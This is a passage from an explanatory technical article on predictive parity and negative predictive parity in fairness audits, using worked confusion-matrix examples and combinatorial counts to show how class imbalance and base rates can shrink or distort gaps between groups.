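# Predictive parity and negative predictive parity under class imbalance

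## What predictive values measure and what it means for them to be equal

Predictive parity is a statistical test of fairness for systems that make yes-or-no predictions about people. A system passes when its positive predictions are right equally often in every group, such as women and men. Negative predictive parity is the same test for negative predictions. Auditors and researchers apply both to systems that predict reoffending, fraud, illness or unpaid loans. The tests are awkward because the result depends both on how the system sorts people and on how common the predicted outcome was in each group.

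### The confusion matrix and the base rate

A binary classifier is a rule that puts each person into one of two classes. By convention, the positive class is the outcome the classifier is built to detect, even if that outcome is bad. In fraud detection, for example, fraudsters are the positive class and everyone else is the negative class. Most classifiers compute a score for each person and flag everyone whose score passes a threshold. Flagging someone means predicting that they belong to the positive class.

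Take a bank that flags the borrowers it expects to default, lends to all of them anyway, and waits to see who repays. (If it turned the flagged borrowers away, it would never learn which flags were right.) Every borrower then falls into one of four cells, according to the prediction and the outcome. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. Here are invented counts for two groups of 200 borrowers each:

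| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and defaulted: true positives (TP) | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged but repaid: false positives (FP) | 15 | 8 |
| Not flagged but defaulted: false negatives (FN) | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged and repaid: true negatives (TN) | 105 | 152 |
| All borrowers | 200 | 200 |

All the fairness measures discussed below are calculated only from these eight numbers, so two classifiers that produce the same eight get the same score on each measure, even if they work differently.

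The base rate of a group, written π, is the share of its members who are actually in the positive class. In group A, 80 of 200 borrowers defaulted, so π is 0.40. In group B, 40 of 200 defaulted, so π is 0.20. The base rate is a fact about the borrowers and their circumstances, and the bank could calculate it without a classifier.

Class imbalance means that one class is much rarer than the other. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) measure it with the imbalance ratio (IR), which is the number of actual positives divided by the number of all cases. A value of 0.5 means perfect balance. The bank's data contain 120 defaults among 400 borrowers, so the IR is 0.30. This is mild on their scale, which treats 1/4 as low imbalance and 1/28 as high. Some other authors divide the larger class by the smaller, which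 gives 2.3 for the same data. The IR describes the dataset as a whole and can hide imbalance within groups. For example, two equally large groups with base rates of 0.9 and 0.1 form a perfectly balanced dataset, although both groups are far from balanced.

### Which people each rate counts

Four rates matter most, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to ask which people each one starts from.

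The positive predictive value, PPV, starts from the people whom the classifier flagged. In group A there are 75 of them, and 60 defaulted:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP) = 60 / 75 = 0.80

The negative predictive value, NPV, starts from the people whom the classifier left alone. There are 125 in group A, and 105 repaid:

NPV = TN / (TN + FN) = 105 / 125 = 0.84

The true positive rate, TPR, starts from the 80 borrowers in group A who actually defaulted. The classifier flagged 60 of them:

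TPR = TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 80 = 0.75

The false positive rate, FPR, starts from the 120 who actually repaid. The classifier flagged 15 of them, all wrongly:

FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 15 / 120 = 0.125

The false negative rate is 1 minus the TPR, and the true negative rate is 1 minus the FPR, so neither carries new information.

PPV and TPR are easy to confuse because they share a numerator. The same 60 borrowers are 80% of those flagged (PPV) and 75% of those who defaulted (TPR). PPV and NPV are the shares of people with a given prediction for whom it was correct, while TPR and FPR are the shares of people with a given outcome whom the classifier flagged. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman writes that the first kind of measure "begins with the score" and the second "begins with reality".

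Whether PPV or the FPR is more useful depends on the person's role. A loan officer reviewing a flagged application knows the prediction but not the outcome, so she can use PPV to judge how far to trust the flag. A borrower who will repay has more reason to care about the FPR, the chance that the classifier will mistakenly flag someone like him.

The starting point also determines when a rate is undefined. If the classifier flags nobody in group B, the PPV there is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but the TPR is 0. If nobody in group B defaults, the TPR is undefined. The starting point also matters when the default rate changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) shows that if defaults become more or less common while defaulters and repayers otherwise look the same as before, TPR and FPR stay the same but PPV changes.

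### Six measures, each a gap between two groups

A gap is one group's value of a rate minus the other's. Six such gaps are in common use:

| Measure | Rate it compares | Group A | Group B | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | PPV | 0.800 | 0.789 | 0.011 |
| Negative predictive parity | NPV | 0.840 | 0.938 | −0.098 |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Predictive equality | FPR | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.075 |
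| Accuracy equality | Share of all predictions that are correct | 0.825 | 0.910 | −0.085 |
| Statistical parity | Share of people flagged | 0.375 | 0.190 | 0.185 |

Predictive parity, also called positive predictive parity, compares PPV across groups, while the similarly named predictive equality compares FPR. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) gives several names for the requirement that both PPV and NPV be equal, including sufficiency and conditional use accuracy equality.

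A term like "predictive parity" can also mean either a condition or a quantity. Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), distinguishes a fairness criterion, which is a condition that a system either meets or fails, from a fairness metric, which is the size of the difference or ratio between groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova defined predictive parity as a criterion, namely equal PPV at a given threshold. In the table, it is a metric. A system meets the criterion exactly when the gap between groups is zero, a case that Brzezinski and colleagues call "perfect fairness".

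The bank's classifier fully satisfies equal opportunity but falls far short of statistical parity, so the verdict on its fairness depends heavily on the choice of measure. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. Both leave the matter to system providers, standards bodies and ultimately the interpretation of discrimination law. Context can rule out some measures. According to the same paper, a doctor has no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis in men and women if the disease is more common in one sex.

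### How small a gap is small enough

The gap is rarely exactly zero in real data, and auditors mostly do not require it to be. According to *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026), they usually test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance on legal, ethical and application-specific grounds. The choice of tolerance can change the conclusion. Tang, Xie and Zhu tested the PPV gap between Black and white defendants in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending, and found with 90% confidence that it was at least 2.5 percentage points. That is a violation if the tolerance is 1 percentage point, but the same data do not establish a violation if the tolerance is 3 points.

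There is no generally accepted threshold for how large a difference between groups must be to count as unequal. In September 2023 Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft rule on testing life insurers' models for discrimination, which Mayer Brown summarised in *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Under the draft, insurers would first check whether approval rates differed significantly between estimated racial groups, and then whether the difference reached five percentage points. That threshold applied to approval rates, so it is closer to a test of statistical parity than of predictive parity. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, which gave guidance on reports due in December 2024, confirmed that the Division had not yet adopted the testing rules.

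Other tolerances apply to ratios. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) accepts any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25, following the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Whether a classifier passes such a test can depend on whether the ratio compares the shares of unflagged borrowers who repaid or the shares who defaulted. In the bank's example, group B's NPV divided by group A's is 1.12, which is within the accepted range. The share of unflagged borrowers who defaulted, which is 1 minus the NPV, is 16% in group A and 6% in group B. The ratio of these shares is about 0.39, well outside the range. The groups differ by 0.098 on either measure, which is one reason to prefer differences. Brzezinski and colleagues also favor differences because they always lie between −1 and 1, are less prone to division by zero and are easier to interpret.

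This example uses a tolerance of 0.05 on the difference, chosen only for illustration. By that standard, the bank's classifier passes predictive parity and equal opportunity but fails the other four tests.

A gap inside the tolerance may still be weak evidence of parity when the groups are small. *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) presents a software package for computing these gaps and demonstrates it on a model that predicts which hospital patients with respiratory failure will die within 28 days. On 1,076 test patients, the PPV was 0.62 for women and 0.66 for men, a gap of −0.04, which is within the tolerance. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 0.13, so the data are compatible with a gap four times the tolerance. The interval for the NPV gap is much narrower, from −0.02 to 0.06, because the model flagged only 17% of the women and 8% of the men. PPV is calculated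 from the flagged patients alone, and NPV from all the others. The model also caught 62% of the women who died but only 38% of the men, a gap large enough to be worrying even without a confidence interval.

### Why anyone would want equal predictive values

The argument for predictive parity is that a flag should indicate the same risk in every group. Suppose that 80% of flagged borrowers in one group default but only 40% in another. A loan officer who treats all flags alike is then too harsh on the second group, and can avoid this only by interpreting flags differently for each group. Equal NPV matters for the same reason when a decision depends on the absence of a flag, as when a hospital sends home a patient who wasn't flagged.

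Hellman accepts that equal predictive values have this meaning but doubts that such equality amounts to fairness. In her view, they bear on what one ought to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how one ought to treat people. That distinction seems right, but the loan officer's case suggests that belief and treatment are hard to separate in practice, since the officer acts on what she believes.

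PPV can differ between two groups even when a given score carries the same risk in both, a property known as calibration, because PPV is an average over everyone above the threshold. Suppose the bank uses a calibrated score and flags every borrower who scores above 0.5. If most of the flagged borrowers in one group score around 0.6 and most of those in the other score around 0.9, flagged borrowers in the second group will default much more often. Chouldechova makes the general point that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold because the spread of scores differs between groups.

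The reverse can also happen, as the bank's classifier shows. Its PPV gap is only 0.011, yet among borrowers who repaid, it wrongly flagged 12.5% of group A and 5% of group B. The higher rate of wrong flags lowers group A's PPV, but defaults are twice as common in group A, which raises it, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the classifier had wrongly flagged 12.5% of repaying borrowers in both groups, it would have wrongly flagged 20 people in group B instead of 8. Group B's PPV would then have been 30 out of 50, or 0.60, and the classifier would have failed the test with a gap of 0.20.

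Class imbalance can make a classifier look fairer than it is. When very few borrowers in either group default, nearly every unflagged borrower repays, whichever borrowers the classifier flags, so the NPV is close to 1 in both groups. Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that class imbalance alone can make high fairness easier to reach on both predictive parity and negative predictive parity. An auditor who finds a gap near zero therefore has to check whether it comes from the classifier or the data.

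## A worked example: two groups as the positive class becomes rare

PPV and NPV can be written in terms of the base rate π, the TPR and the FPR. Changing only the base rate and observing the gaps then helps show whether a gap comes from the classifier or from the data.

### From error rates to predictive values

Take a group of n people. It contains πn actual positives, and the classifier flags a share TPR of them, which makes πn·TPR true positives. The other (1−π)n people are actual negatives, and the classifier flags a share FPR of them, which makes (1−π)n·FPR false positives. Dividing the true positives by all the flags cancels the n and gives

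PPV = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1−π)·FPR)

Counting the unflagged people in the same way gives

NPV = (1−π)·TNR / ((1−π)·TNR + π·FNR)

Both formulas apply Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of a flag given the outcome into the probability of the outcome given a flag. For group A of the bank's borrowers, with π = 0.40, TPR = 0.75 and FPR = 0.125, the first formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.075) = 0.80, which matches the direct count.

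Altman and Bland (1994) applied these formulas to a liver scan in *Diagnostic tests 2*. In the original study, 75% of the patients had an abnormal liver, and the scan's PPV was 0.88. Its NPV was 54/81, or 0.67 (the article prints 0.59, apparently a slip). If doctors used the same scan in a clinic where only 25% of patients had an abnormal liver, the PPV would be 0.45 and the NPV 0.95, even though the scan would distinguish normal from abnormal livers equally well.

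The formulas become simpler in terms of odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so a base rate of 0.10 means odds of 1 to 9. Rearranging gives

PPV / (1−PPV) = (TPR/FPR) × π/(1−π)

(1−NPV) / NPV = (FNR/TNR) × π/(1−π)

The positive likelihood ratio, LR+, is TPR/FPR, or how many times more likely the classifier is to flag an actual positive than an actual negative. The negative likelihood ratio, LR−, is FNR/TNR. A flag multiplies the odds that someone is positive by LR+, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by LR−. The course notes *Binary diagnostic tests* illustrate this with mammography, which has an LR+ of about 27. Among British women aged 59, the odds of breast cancer are about 1 to 21. A positive mammogram raises those odds to about 27 to 21, a PPV of 56%.

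### Example 1: fixed errors, changing base rate

Suppose an insurer uses a classifier to look for fraudulent claims by customers in two groups. The FPR is 0.10 in both groups. The TPR is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B, so the classifier catches eight in ten fraudsters in A and only half of those in B. Both groups have the same base rate. The table shows what happens as that base rate changes and the error rates stay fixed. (A base rate of 0.9 would be strange for insurance claims in general, but it could arise if the insurer checked only claims that already looked suspicious.)

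| Base rate π | NPV, A | NPV, B | NPV gap | PPV, A | PPV, B | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.008 |
| 0.7 | 0.659 | 0.435 | 0.223 | 0.949 | 0.921 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.643 | 0.175 | 0.889 | 0.833 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.976 | 0.942 | 0.034 | 0.471 | 0.357 | 0.113 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.296 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.027 |

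The gaps come from unrounded values, so some differ in the last digit from the gap between the rounded figures. The TPR gap, which equal opportunity measures, is 0.30 in every row.

The NPV gap almost disappears as fraud becomes rare. With 10,000 customers in each group and a base rate of 0.5, each group has 5,000 fraudsters. The classifier misses 1,000 of them in A and 2,500 in B, and leaves 4,500 honest customers unflagged in each group. Fraudsters therefore make up 18% of the unflagged customers in A and 36% in B. At a base rate of 0.01, each group has only 100 fraudsters, and the classifier misses 20 in A and 50 in B. It still misses two and a half times as many in B, but both numbers are tiny compared with the 8,910 honest customers left unflagged in each group. Fraudsters now make up 0.2% of the unflagged customers in A and 0.6% in B. The ratio of these shares still shows the contrast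 between the groups, but the difference between them is very small.

The PPV gap first grows and then shrinks. With 10,000 customers in each group, the flags divide as follows:

| Base rate π | True flags, A | True flags, B | False flags in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7,200 | 4,500 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 800 | 500 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 50 | 990 |

When fraud is very common, there are few honest customers to flag by mistake. A hundred false flags barely affect the PPV in either group, even though B has far fewer true flags. At a base rate of 0.1, false flags are about as numerous as true ones, so the difference between A's 800 true flags and B's 500 has a large effect on PPV. At 0.01, false flags far outnumber true ones in both groups, and both PPVs fall towards zero, so the gap between them is small.

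The odds form shows where the gap is largest. LR+ is 8 in group A and 5 in group B. Writing ω for the base-rate odds π/(1−π),

PPV gap = 8ω/(1+8ω) − 5ω/(1+5ω) = 3 / (1/ω + 13 + 40ω)

The PPV gap is largest when 1/ω + 40ω is smallest, which happens at ω = 1/√40, or a base rate of about 0.137. The gap there is 0.117. The NPV gap peaks at 0.225, at a much higher base rate of about 0.74.

An audit's result therefore depends heavily on when and where the auditor collects the data. With a tolerance of 0.05, this classifier fails predictive parity at base rates between about 0.02 and 0.54, and negative predictive parity between about 0.15 and 0.98. It fails only predictive parity at a base rate of 0.12 and only negative predictive parity at 0.60. At 0.01 it passes both tests, although it misses half the fraudsters in one group and a fifth in the other.

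### Why the NPV gap must be small when positives are rare

The NPV gap also shrinks beyond this example, under the mild assumption that the classifier is no worse than chance in each group, meaning that its TPR is at least as large as its FPR. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that the two rates are equal when a classifier's scores have the same distribution among positives and negatives, and so carry no information. *Binary diagnostic tests* calls a test "harmful" if its TPR is below its FPR, and points out that swapping the test's two labels makes it useful.

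The proof takes three steps. If TPR ≥ FPR, then FNR ≤ TNR, because FNR is 1 − TPR and TNR is 1 − FPR. Now replace FNR by TNR in the denominator of the NPV formula. This can only make the denominator larger, and it becomes (1−π)·TNR + π·TNR, which is just TNR. Therefore

NPV ≥ (1−π)·TNR / TNR = 1 − π

Since NPV is a proportion, it cannot exceed 1, so it must lie between 1−π and 1, a range as wide as the base rate π. The NPV gap is largest when one group's NPV is 1 and the other's is at its minimum, so the gap can never exceed the larger of the two base rates. If the classifier flags everyone, the NPV is undefined and there is no gap to bound.

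The minimum, 1−π, is the share of customers someone would be right about if they ignored the classifier and assumed that every customer was honest. In *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* (2006), Linn and Grunau measure what a test adds to this prior knowledge as PPV minus the prevalence for a positive result and NPV minus (1 − prevalence) for a negative one. One of their examples is a heart-disease test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 9%. Among patients with a 5% prevalence, its NPV is 97.7%, but 95% of those patients are healthy anyway, so a negative result adds only 2.7 percentage points, while a positive result adds 20.9.

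A gap below 0.05 is within the range that Asiaee and Aryan call typical when they discuss statistical parity. If an auditor applies that tolerance to negative predictive parity, and both base rates are below 5%, every classifier that is no worse than chance passes. That includes a classifier that is perfect in group A and flags people at random in group B. At a base rate of 4% in both groups, its NPVs are 1.00 and 0.96, a gap of 0.04, while its PPVs are 1.00 and 0.04.

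The assumption matters. If 4% of customers are fraudsters and the classifier misses all of them while flagging 90% of honest customers, its NPV is only 0.71. So when positives are rare, an NPV gap larger than both base rates means that the classifier did worse than chance on the audited cases in at least one group, though this could be random variation if that group is small.

### Why PPV has more room

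The same argument gives a minimum for PPV. If TPR ≥ FPR, replacing FPR by TPR in the denominator of the PPV formula shows that PPV ≥ π. PPV can therefore lie anywhere from π to 1, which is nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 when positives are rare.

In the odds form, an unflagged person's prior odds of being positive are multiplied by LR−, which lies between 0 and 1 for a classifier that is no worse than chance. Small odds therefore stay small, and an unflagged person is almost certainly negative whatever the classifier's quality. A flagged person's odds are multiplied by LR+, which is at least 1 and has no upper limit, so small odds can stay small or become very large.

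*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives a constructed example from criminal justice in which a tool predicts violent re-arrest by counting recorded risk factors. Both groups of defendants have a base rate of 3%, and the tool flags 62.4% of actual positives in each. But the police watch one group more closely, so its members collect more recorded risk factors even if they will not go on to be violent. The FPR is 14.8% in that group and 1.1% in the other, and the PPVs are 11% and 64%, respectively. Applying the NPV formula to the same figures gives about 0.987 and 0.988, so comparing only NPVs would miss the thirteenfold difference in FPR.

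PPV can differ between the groups, but it may not. When the outcome is rare, a high PPV requires a very discriminating classifier. Pollanen calculates that with a base rate of 1%, LR+ must be at least 99 for even half the flags to be correct. In Example 1, LR+ is 8 in one group and 5 in the other, so both PPVs are near the bottom of their range at that base rate. A small PPV gap may then show only that the classifier is weak in both groups. The small NPV gap is even less informative, because it would exist even if the classifier were excellent in one group and useless in the other.

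### When negatives are rare

The asymmetry reverses when most people are positive. For a classifier that is no worse than chance, PPV lies between π and 1, so the PPV gap cannot exceed 1 minus the smaller base rate. If both base rates are above 95%, every such classifier satisfies predictive parity at a tolerance of 0.05, while NPV can lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The PPV gap is already the smaller of the two in the top row of Example 1, at 0.008 compared with an NPV gap of 0.167.

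The lenient measure is whichever one evaluates predictions of the more common class, because most of those predictions would be right even if the classifier made them at random. In practice this is usually NPV, since people tend to build classifiers to find rare things such as fraud or disease.

Research on diagnostic tests, where doctors often do not know the prevalence accurately, reaches the same conclusion. In *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* (2024), Ben-Haim and Dacso consider a test with a TPR and TNR of 0.9 and an estimated prevalence of 0.15, which gives an estimated PPV of 0.61 and NPV of 0.98. If the true prevalence is anywhere between 0.10 and 0.20, PPV can range from 0.50 to 0.69, but NPV only from 0.97 to 0.99. Ben-Haim and Dacso conclude that errors in the prevalence matter more for PPV when the prevalence is low and more for NPV when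 it is high. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) reports that, in a comparison of models, PPV fluctuated a lot at low prevalence and NPV fluctuated most at high prevalence.

Balayla (2021), in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems*, identifies the prevalence at which the PPV curve bends most sharply, and a higher one for NPV. For the classifier's error rates in group A of Example 1, these points are about 0.26 and 0.68. Below 0.26, PPV falls by more than one percentage point for each one-point fall in the base rate. Above 0.68, NPV falls by more than one point for each one-point rise in the base rate. If two groups share these error rates and the outcome is rare in both, a small difference in their base rates therefore changes PPV more than NPV.

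### Examples 2 and 3: PPV gaps that mislead

In Example 1, both groups had the same base rate. Real groups usually have different base rates, and PPV can then mislead in either direction. The table shows group A and two versions of group B, each with 1,000 customers.

| | Group A | Group B, Example 2 | Group B, Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
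| FPR | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| True positives | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| False positives | 90 | 95 | 180 |
| False negatives | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| True negatives | 810 | 855 | 620 |
| PPV | 0.471 | 0.296 | 0.471 |
| NPV | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.939 |

Example 2 shows a false finding of unfairness. The classifier has identical error rates in the two groups, so a fraudster is equally likely to be caught in either, and an honest customer is equally likely to be falsely flagged. But fraud is half as common in B, so B has half as many true flags and a similar number of false ones. The PPV gap is 0.174, more than three times the tolerance of 0.05, while the NPV gap is only 0.013 in absolute value.

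The PPV gap still matters to anyone acting on the flags, since about 70% of flagged customers in B are honest, compared with 53% in A. But it does not imply that the classifier makes more errors with customers in B. To close the gap by cutting false flags in B while keeping the TPR at 0.8, the insurer would have to lower the FPR there to about 0.047. Honest customers in A would then be more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged as those in B.

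The effect of a difference in base rates depends on how high the base rates are. If the error rates stay the same but the base rates are 0.60 and 0.55, again five points apart, the PPVs are 0.923 and 0.907, and the classifier easily passes predictive parity. When the outcome is rare, PPV is more nearly proportional to the base rate. Ben-Haim and Dacso describe a stool test for bowel cancer with a TPR of 66.7% and a TNR of 62.3%. Its PPV is 16% at a prevalence of 10% and 31% at a prevalence of 20%. They suggest that this difference could determine whether a patient gets watchful waiting or a colonoscopy.

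**Example 3: false fairness.** Fraud is twice as common in B as in A, and the classifier wrongly flags 22.5% of honest customers in B but only 10% in A. It still passes three fairness criteria. The effects of these two differences on PPV nearly cancelled in the bank's data and cancel exactly here: 160 of 340 flags are correct in B and 80 of 170 in A, so the PPV gap is zero and predictive parity holds exactly. The classifier also satisfies equal opportunity, and with an NPV gap of 0.037 it passes negative predictive parity at a tolerance of 0.05.

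The insurer also could not fix this while keeping both PPV and TPR equal. By the odds form, equal PPVs require LR+ to be lower in the group with the higher base-rate odds, by a factor equal to the ratio of those odds. The odds here are 1 to 4 in B and 1 to 9 in A, a ratio of 2.25, so with equal TPRs, the FPR in B must be 2.25 times as high. Chouldechova derived an equivalent identity to explain the error rates of COMPAS. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also notes that equal opportunity and predictive parity are compatible when base rates differ, but only if the FPRs differ too, and advises practitioners to consider that drawback before aiming for both.

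Checking NPV as well as PPV helps only when the outcome is fairly common. If B's base rate were 0.30, keeping PPV and TPR equal across the groups would require an FPR of 0.386 in B. The NPV gap would be 0.098, and the classifier would fail negative predictive parity. But if the base rates were 0.01 in A and 0.02 in B, the FPR in B would still have to be about twice A's, while the NPV gap would be only 0.003. At these base rates, no classifier that is at least as good as chance in both groups could have an NPV gap above 0.02.

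## A count of every possible result for 56 cases

The examples so far use error rates chosen to make a point, so they cannot show how often class imbalance produces a small gap. Brzezinski and colleagues instead fix the number of people, list every result a classifier could produce, and look at how six fairness measures are distributed across those results.

### How the count works

A result here is a set of eight counts: TP, FP, FN and TN for group A, and the same four for group B. Brzezinski and colleagues generate every result whose counts add up to 56. Each result corresponds to one way of dividing a row of 56 stars into eight runs, some possibly empty, by inserting seven bars. The stars and bars fill 63 positions, and there are 553,270,671 ways to choose 7 of them for the bars, so there are that many results. Listing them all took 82 minutes. The list for a much larger total would not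 have fitted into the computer's 32 GB of memory.

For each result, they calculate the six gaps. They then draw a histogram of each measure at values of 1/28, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 27/28 for both the imbalance ratio (IR) and the group share, meaning group A's share of the 56 people. Every result counts equally, so the bar at zero gives the share of results with perfect fairness. They call this share a probability, which is correct only if all results are equally likely.

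The histograms summarise very different numbers of results. There are 809,999 possible results when IR and group share are both 1/2, and 1,074 when both are 1/28.

The method comes from *On the Dynamics of Classification Measures for Imbalanced and Streaming Data* by Brzezinski, Stefanowski and colleagues (2019), which covers ordinary performance measures, without groups. They counted the possible results for 160 cases. PPV exceeds 0.9 in 1,155 of 1,661 results if 150 of the cases are positive, but in just 11 if only 10 are positive. PPVs therefore tend to be low when positives are rare and high when they are common. If the PPVs of two groups are both mostly low or both mostly high, the gap between them will often be small.

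### Eight properties and which measures have them

Brzezinski and colleagues propose eight properties that a fairness measure might usefully have. The six measures fall into pairs that behave alike:

| Property | What it requires | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, predictive equality | Predictive parity, negative predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity to IR changes | Same distribution at every IR | No | No | No |
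| Immunity to group-share changes | Same distribution at every group share | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Resolution stability | Many different values at every IR and group share | Yes | No | No |
| Fairness symmetry | Distribution symmetrical around zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| IR symmetry | Same distribution at IR and 1 − IR | Yes | No | No |
| Group-share symmetry | Same distribution when the groups exchange sizes | Yes | Yes | No |
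| Perfect fairness stability | Nearly constant chance of a zero gap | Yes | No | No |
| Undefined values | Few or none | Only if a group is empty | When a group is very small, or when positives (equal opportunity) or negatives (predictive equality) are rare | When a group is very small |

Both predictive parities fail all seven of the stability and symmetry properties. Accuracy equality and statistical parity fail only the two immunity properties, fewer than any other measure, which is the basis for the advice to prefer them on imbalanced data. The same paper tests this ranking with six classifiers trained on census data.

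The denominators explain much of the pattern. Accuracy equality and statistical parity divide by the size of the group, which doesn't depend on the outcomes or the predictions. TPR divides by the number of actual positives and FPR by the number of actual negatives, so each has a small denominator when its class is rare. PPV divides by the number of positive predictions and NPV by the number of negative predictions, and a full list of results includes every value of these down to zero.

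Predictive parity and equal opportunity can be undefined for different reasons. If half of the 56 people are positive, the PPV gap is undefined in 1.1% of results when the groups are equally large, but in 30% when group A has only two members, because the classifier often flags neither of them. Equal opportunity is undefined when a group has no positives. With equal groups and only two positives among the 56 people, both positives belong to the same group in 60% of results, so the other group has no TPR.

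The eight properties describe how easily a measure's value can be compared between datasets of different composition. They could be stated just as easily for a measure unrelated to fairness, so they don't show whether equal PPVs are desirable.

### What "asymmetric" means

Brzezinski and colleagues write that the two predictive parities behave asymmetrically. In their results table, a distribution is asymmetric if it leans towards one group, for example if gaps favoring A are more common, or larger, than gaps favoring B. This doesn't mean that negative predictive parity is easier to satisfy than predictive parity when positives are rare, though a reader might infer that because NPV gaps have to be small in that case.

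This cannot happen when the groups are equally large, because every result has a counterpart with the counts of A and B swapped. The two gaps have the same size and opposite signs, so the histogram is symmetric around zero at any IR.

With unequal groups it can happen. Take the smallest case in the paper, in which A has two members, B has 54, and only two of the 56 people are positive. Counting through the 1,074 results by hand gives the following:

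| PPV gap (A − B) | Results |
|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 161 |
| Between 0 and 1 | 158 |
| Exactly 0 | 159 |
| Between −1 and 0 | 262 |
| Exactly −1 | 5 |
| Undefined | 329 |

A gap of 1 means that every flag in A is right and every flag in B is wrong. This is 32 times as common as the reverse. If A contains a positive, it has at most one negative that the classifier could flag by mistake, so a perfect PPV is easy to reach. B always has at least 52 negatives, and the classifier must flag none of them to reach a perfect PPV there. If 54 of the 56 people are positive instead, the table is reversed and leans towards B.

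The lean matters when one group is much smaller than the other, as minorities often are, because it can make a measure seem to favor that group or work against it. Perfect fairness, meaning a gap of zero, also becomes more common at extreme IRs, but this has a separate cause, since it happens with equal groups too. Brzezinski and colleagues combine the two findings in their discussion, writing that the parities behave asymmetrically depending on the IR and that this makes high fairness easier to achieve. A smaller count shows why zero gaps become more common.

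### Why zero gaps are common at extreme IRs

Suppose each group has 28 members, 14 positive and 14 negative. This simplifies the problem by fixing the number of positives in each group. The full count fixes only the total and includes every way of dividing it between the groups.

In one group, TP and FP can each be anything from 0 to 14, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible results. The two groups together have 225 × 225 = 50,625 possible pairs of results. Their PPVs are equal when the ratio of true to false positives is the same in both groups. A group's PPV is 0 in 14 results, those where TP is 0 and FP is between 1 and 14, so the groups tie at 0 in 14 × 14 = 196 pairs. They also tie at 1 and at 1/2 in 196 pairs each. Fewer results produce each of the other 126 possible values of PPV, which together account for only 386 ties. The total is 974 ties, or 1.9% of all pairs.

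Now suppose each group has 1 positive and 27 negatives. TP is either 0 or 1, and FP is between 0 and 27, so each group has 56 possible results and there are 3,136 pairs. If the classifier misses the group's one positive and flags anyone else, the PPV is 0. That happens in 27 of the 56 results, so both groups have a PPV of 0 in 27 × 27 = 729 pairs. If the classifier catches the positive, the PPV is 1/(1 + FP), which is different for each of the 28 values of FP, so this adds only 28 ties. In total, the groups have equal PPVs in 757 pairs, or 24.1% of all pairs.

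The chance of perfect predictive parity has risen from 1.9% to 24.1%. In 729 of the 757 pairs with perfect parity, however, the classifier is wrong about everyone it flags. An auditor would report a gap of zero for these pairs because precision is zero in both groups.

Negative predictive parity also holds in 757 pairs, but for nearly the opposite reason. If the classifier flags a group's one positive, everyone left unflagged is a negative, so the NPV is 1 as long as anyone is left unflagged. Both groups have an NPV of 1 in 729 of the 757 pairs. Such a classifier may be useful or nearly useless, since it could flag 26 of the 27 negatives in one group and none in the other, and both NPVs would still be 1.

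Applying the same count to all six measures shows how unusual this sensitivity is. Each figure is the percentage of pairs with a gap of exactly zero:

| Measure | 14 positives, 14 negatives per group | 1 positive, 27 negatives | 27 positives, 1 negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | 1.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Negative predictive parity | 1.9 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| Equal opportunity | 6.7 | 50.0 | 3.6 |
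| Predictive equality | 6.7 | 3.6 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy equality | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Statistical parity | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Rare positives affect equal opportunity even more than predictive parity. With one positive per group, each TPR is either 0 or 1, so the gap can only be −1, 0 or 1. Brzezinski and colleagues call this poor resolution. Unlike predictive parity, equal opportunity has this problem only when positives are rare, and an auditor can predict it by counting the positives.

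The findings change little when the positives can be divided between the groups in any way. With two positives among 56 people in two equal groups, there are 7,834 possible results, and the PPV gap is zero in 2,213 of them (28.2%).

### Swapping the labels

The two rows for the predictive parities are identical, and they have to be. The proof uses two ways of relabeling a result.

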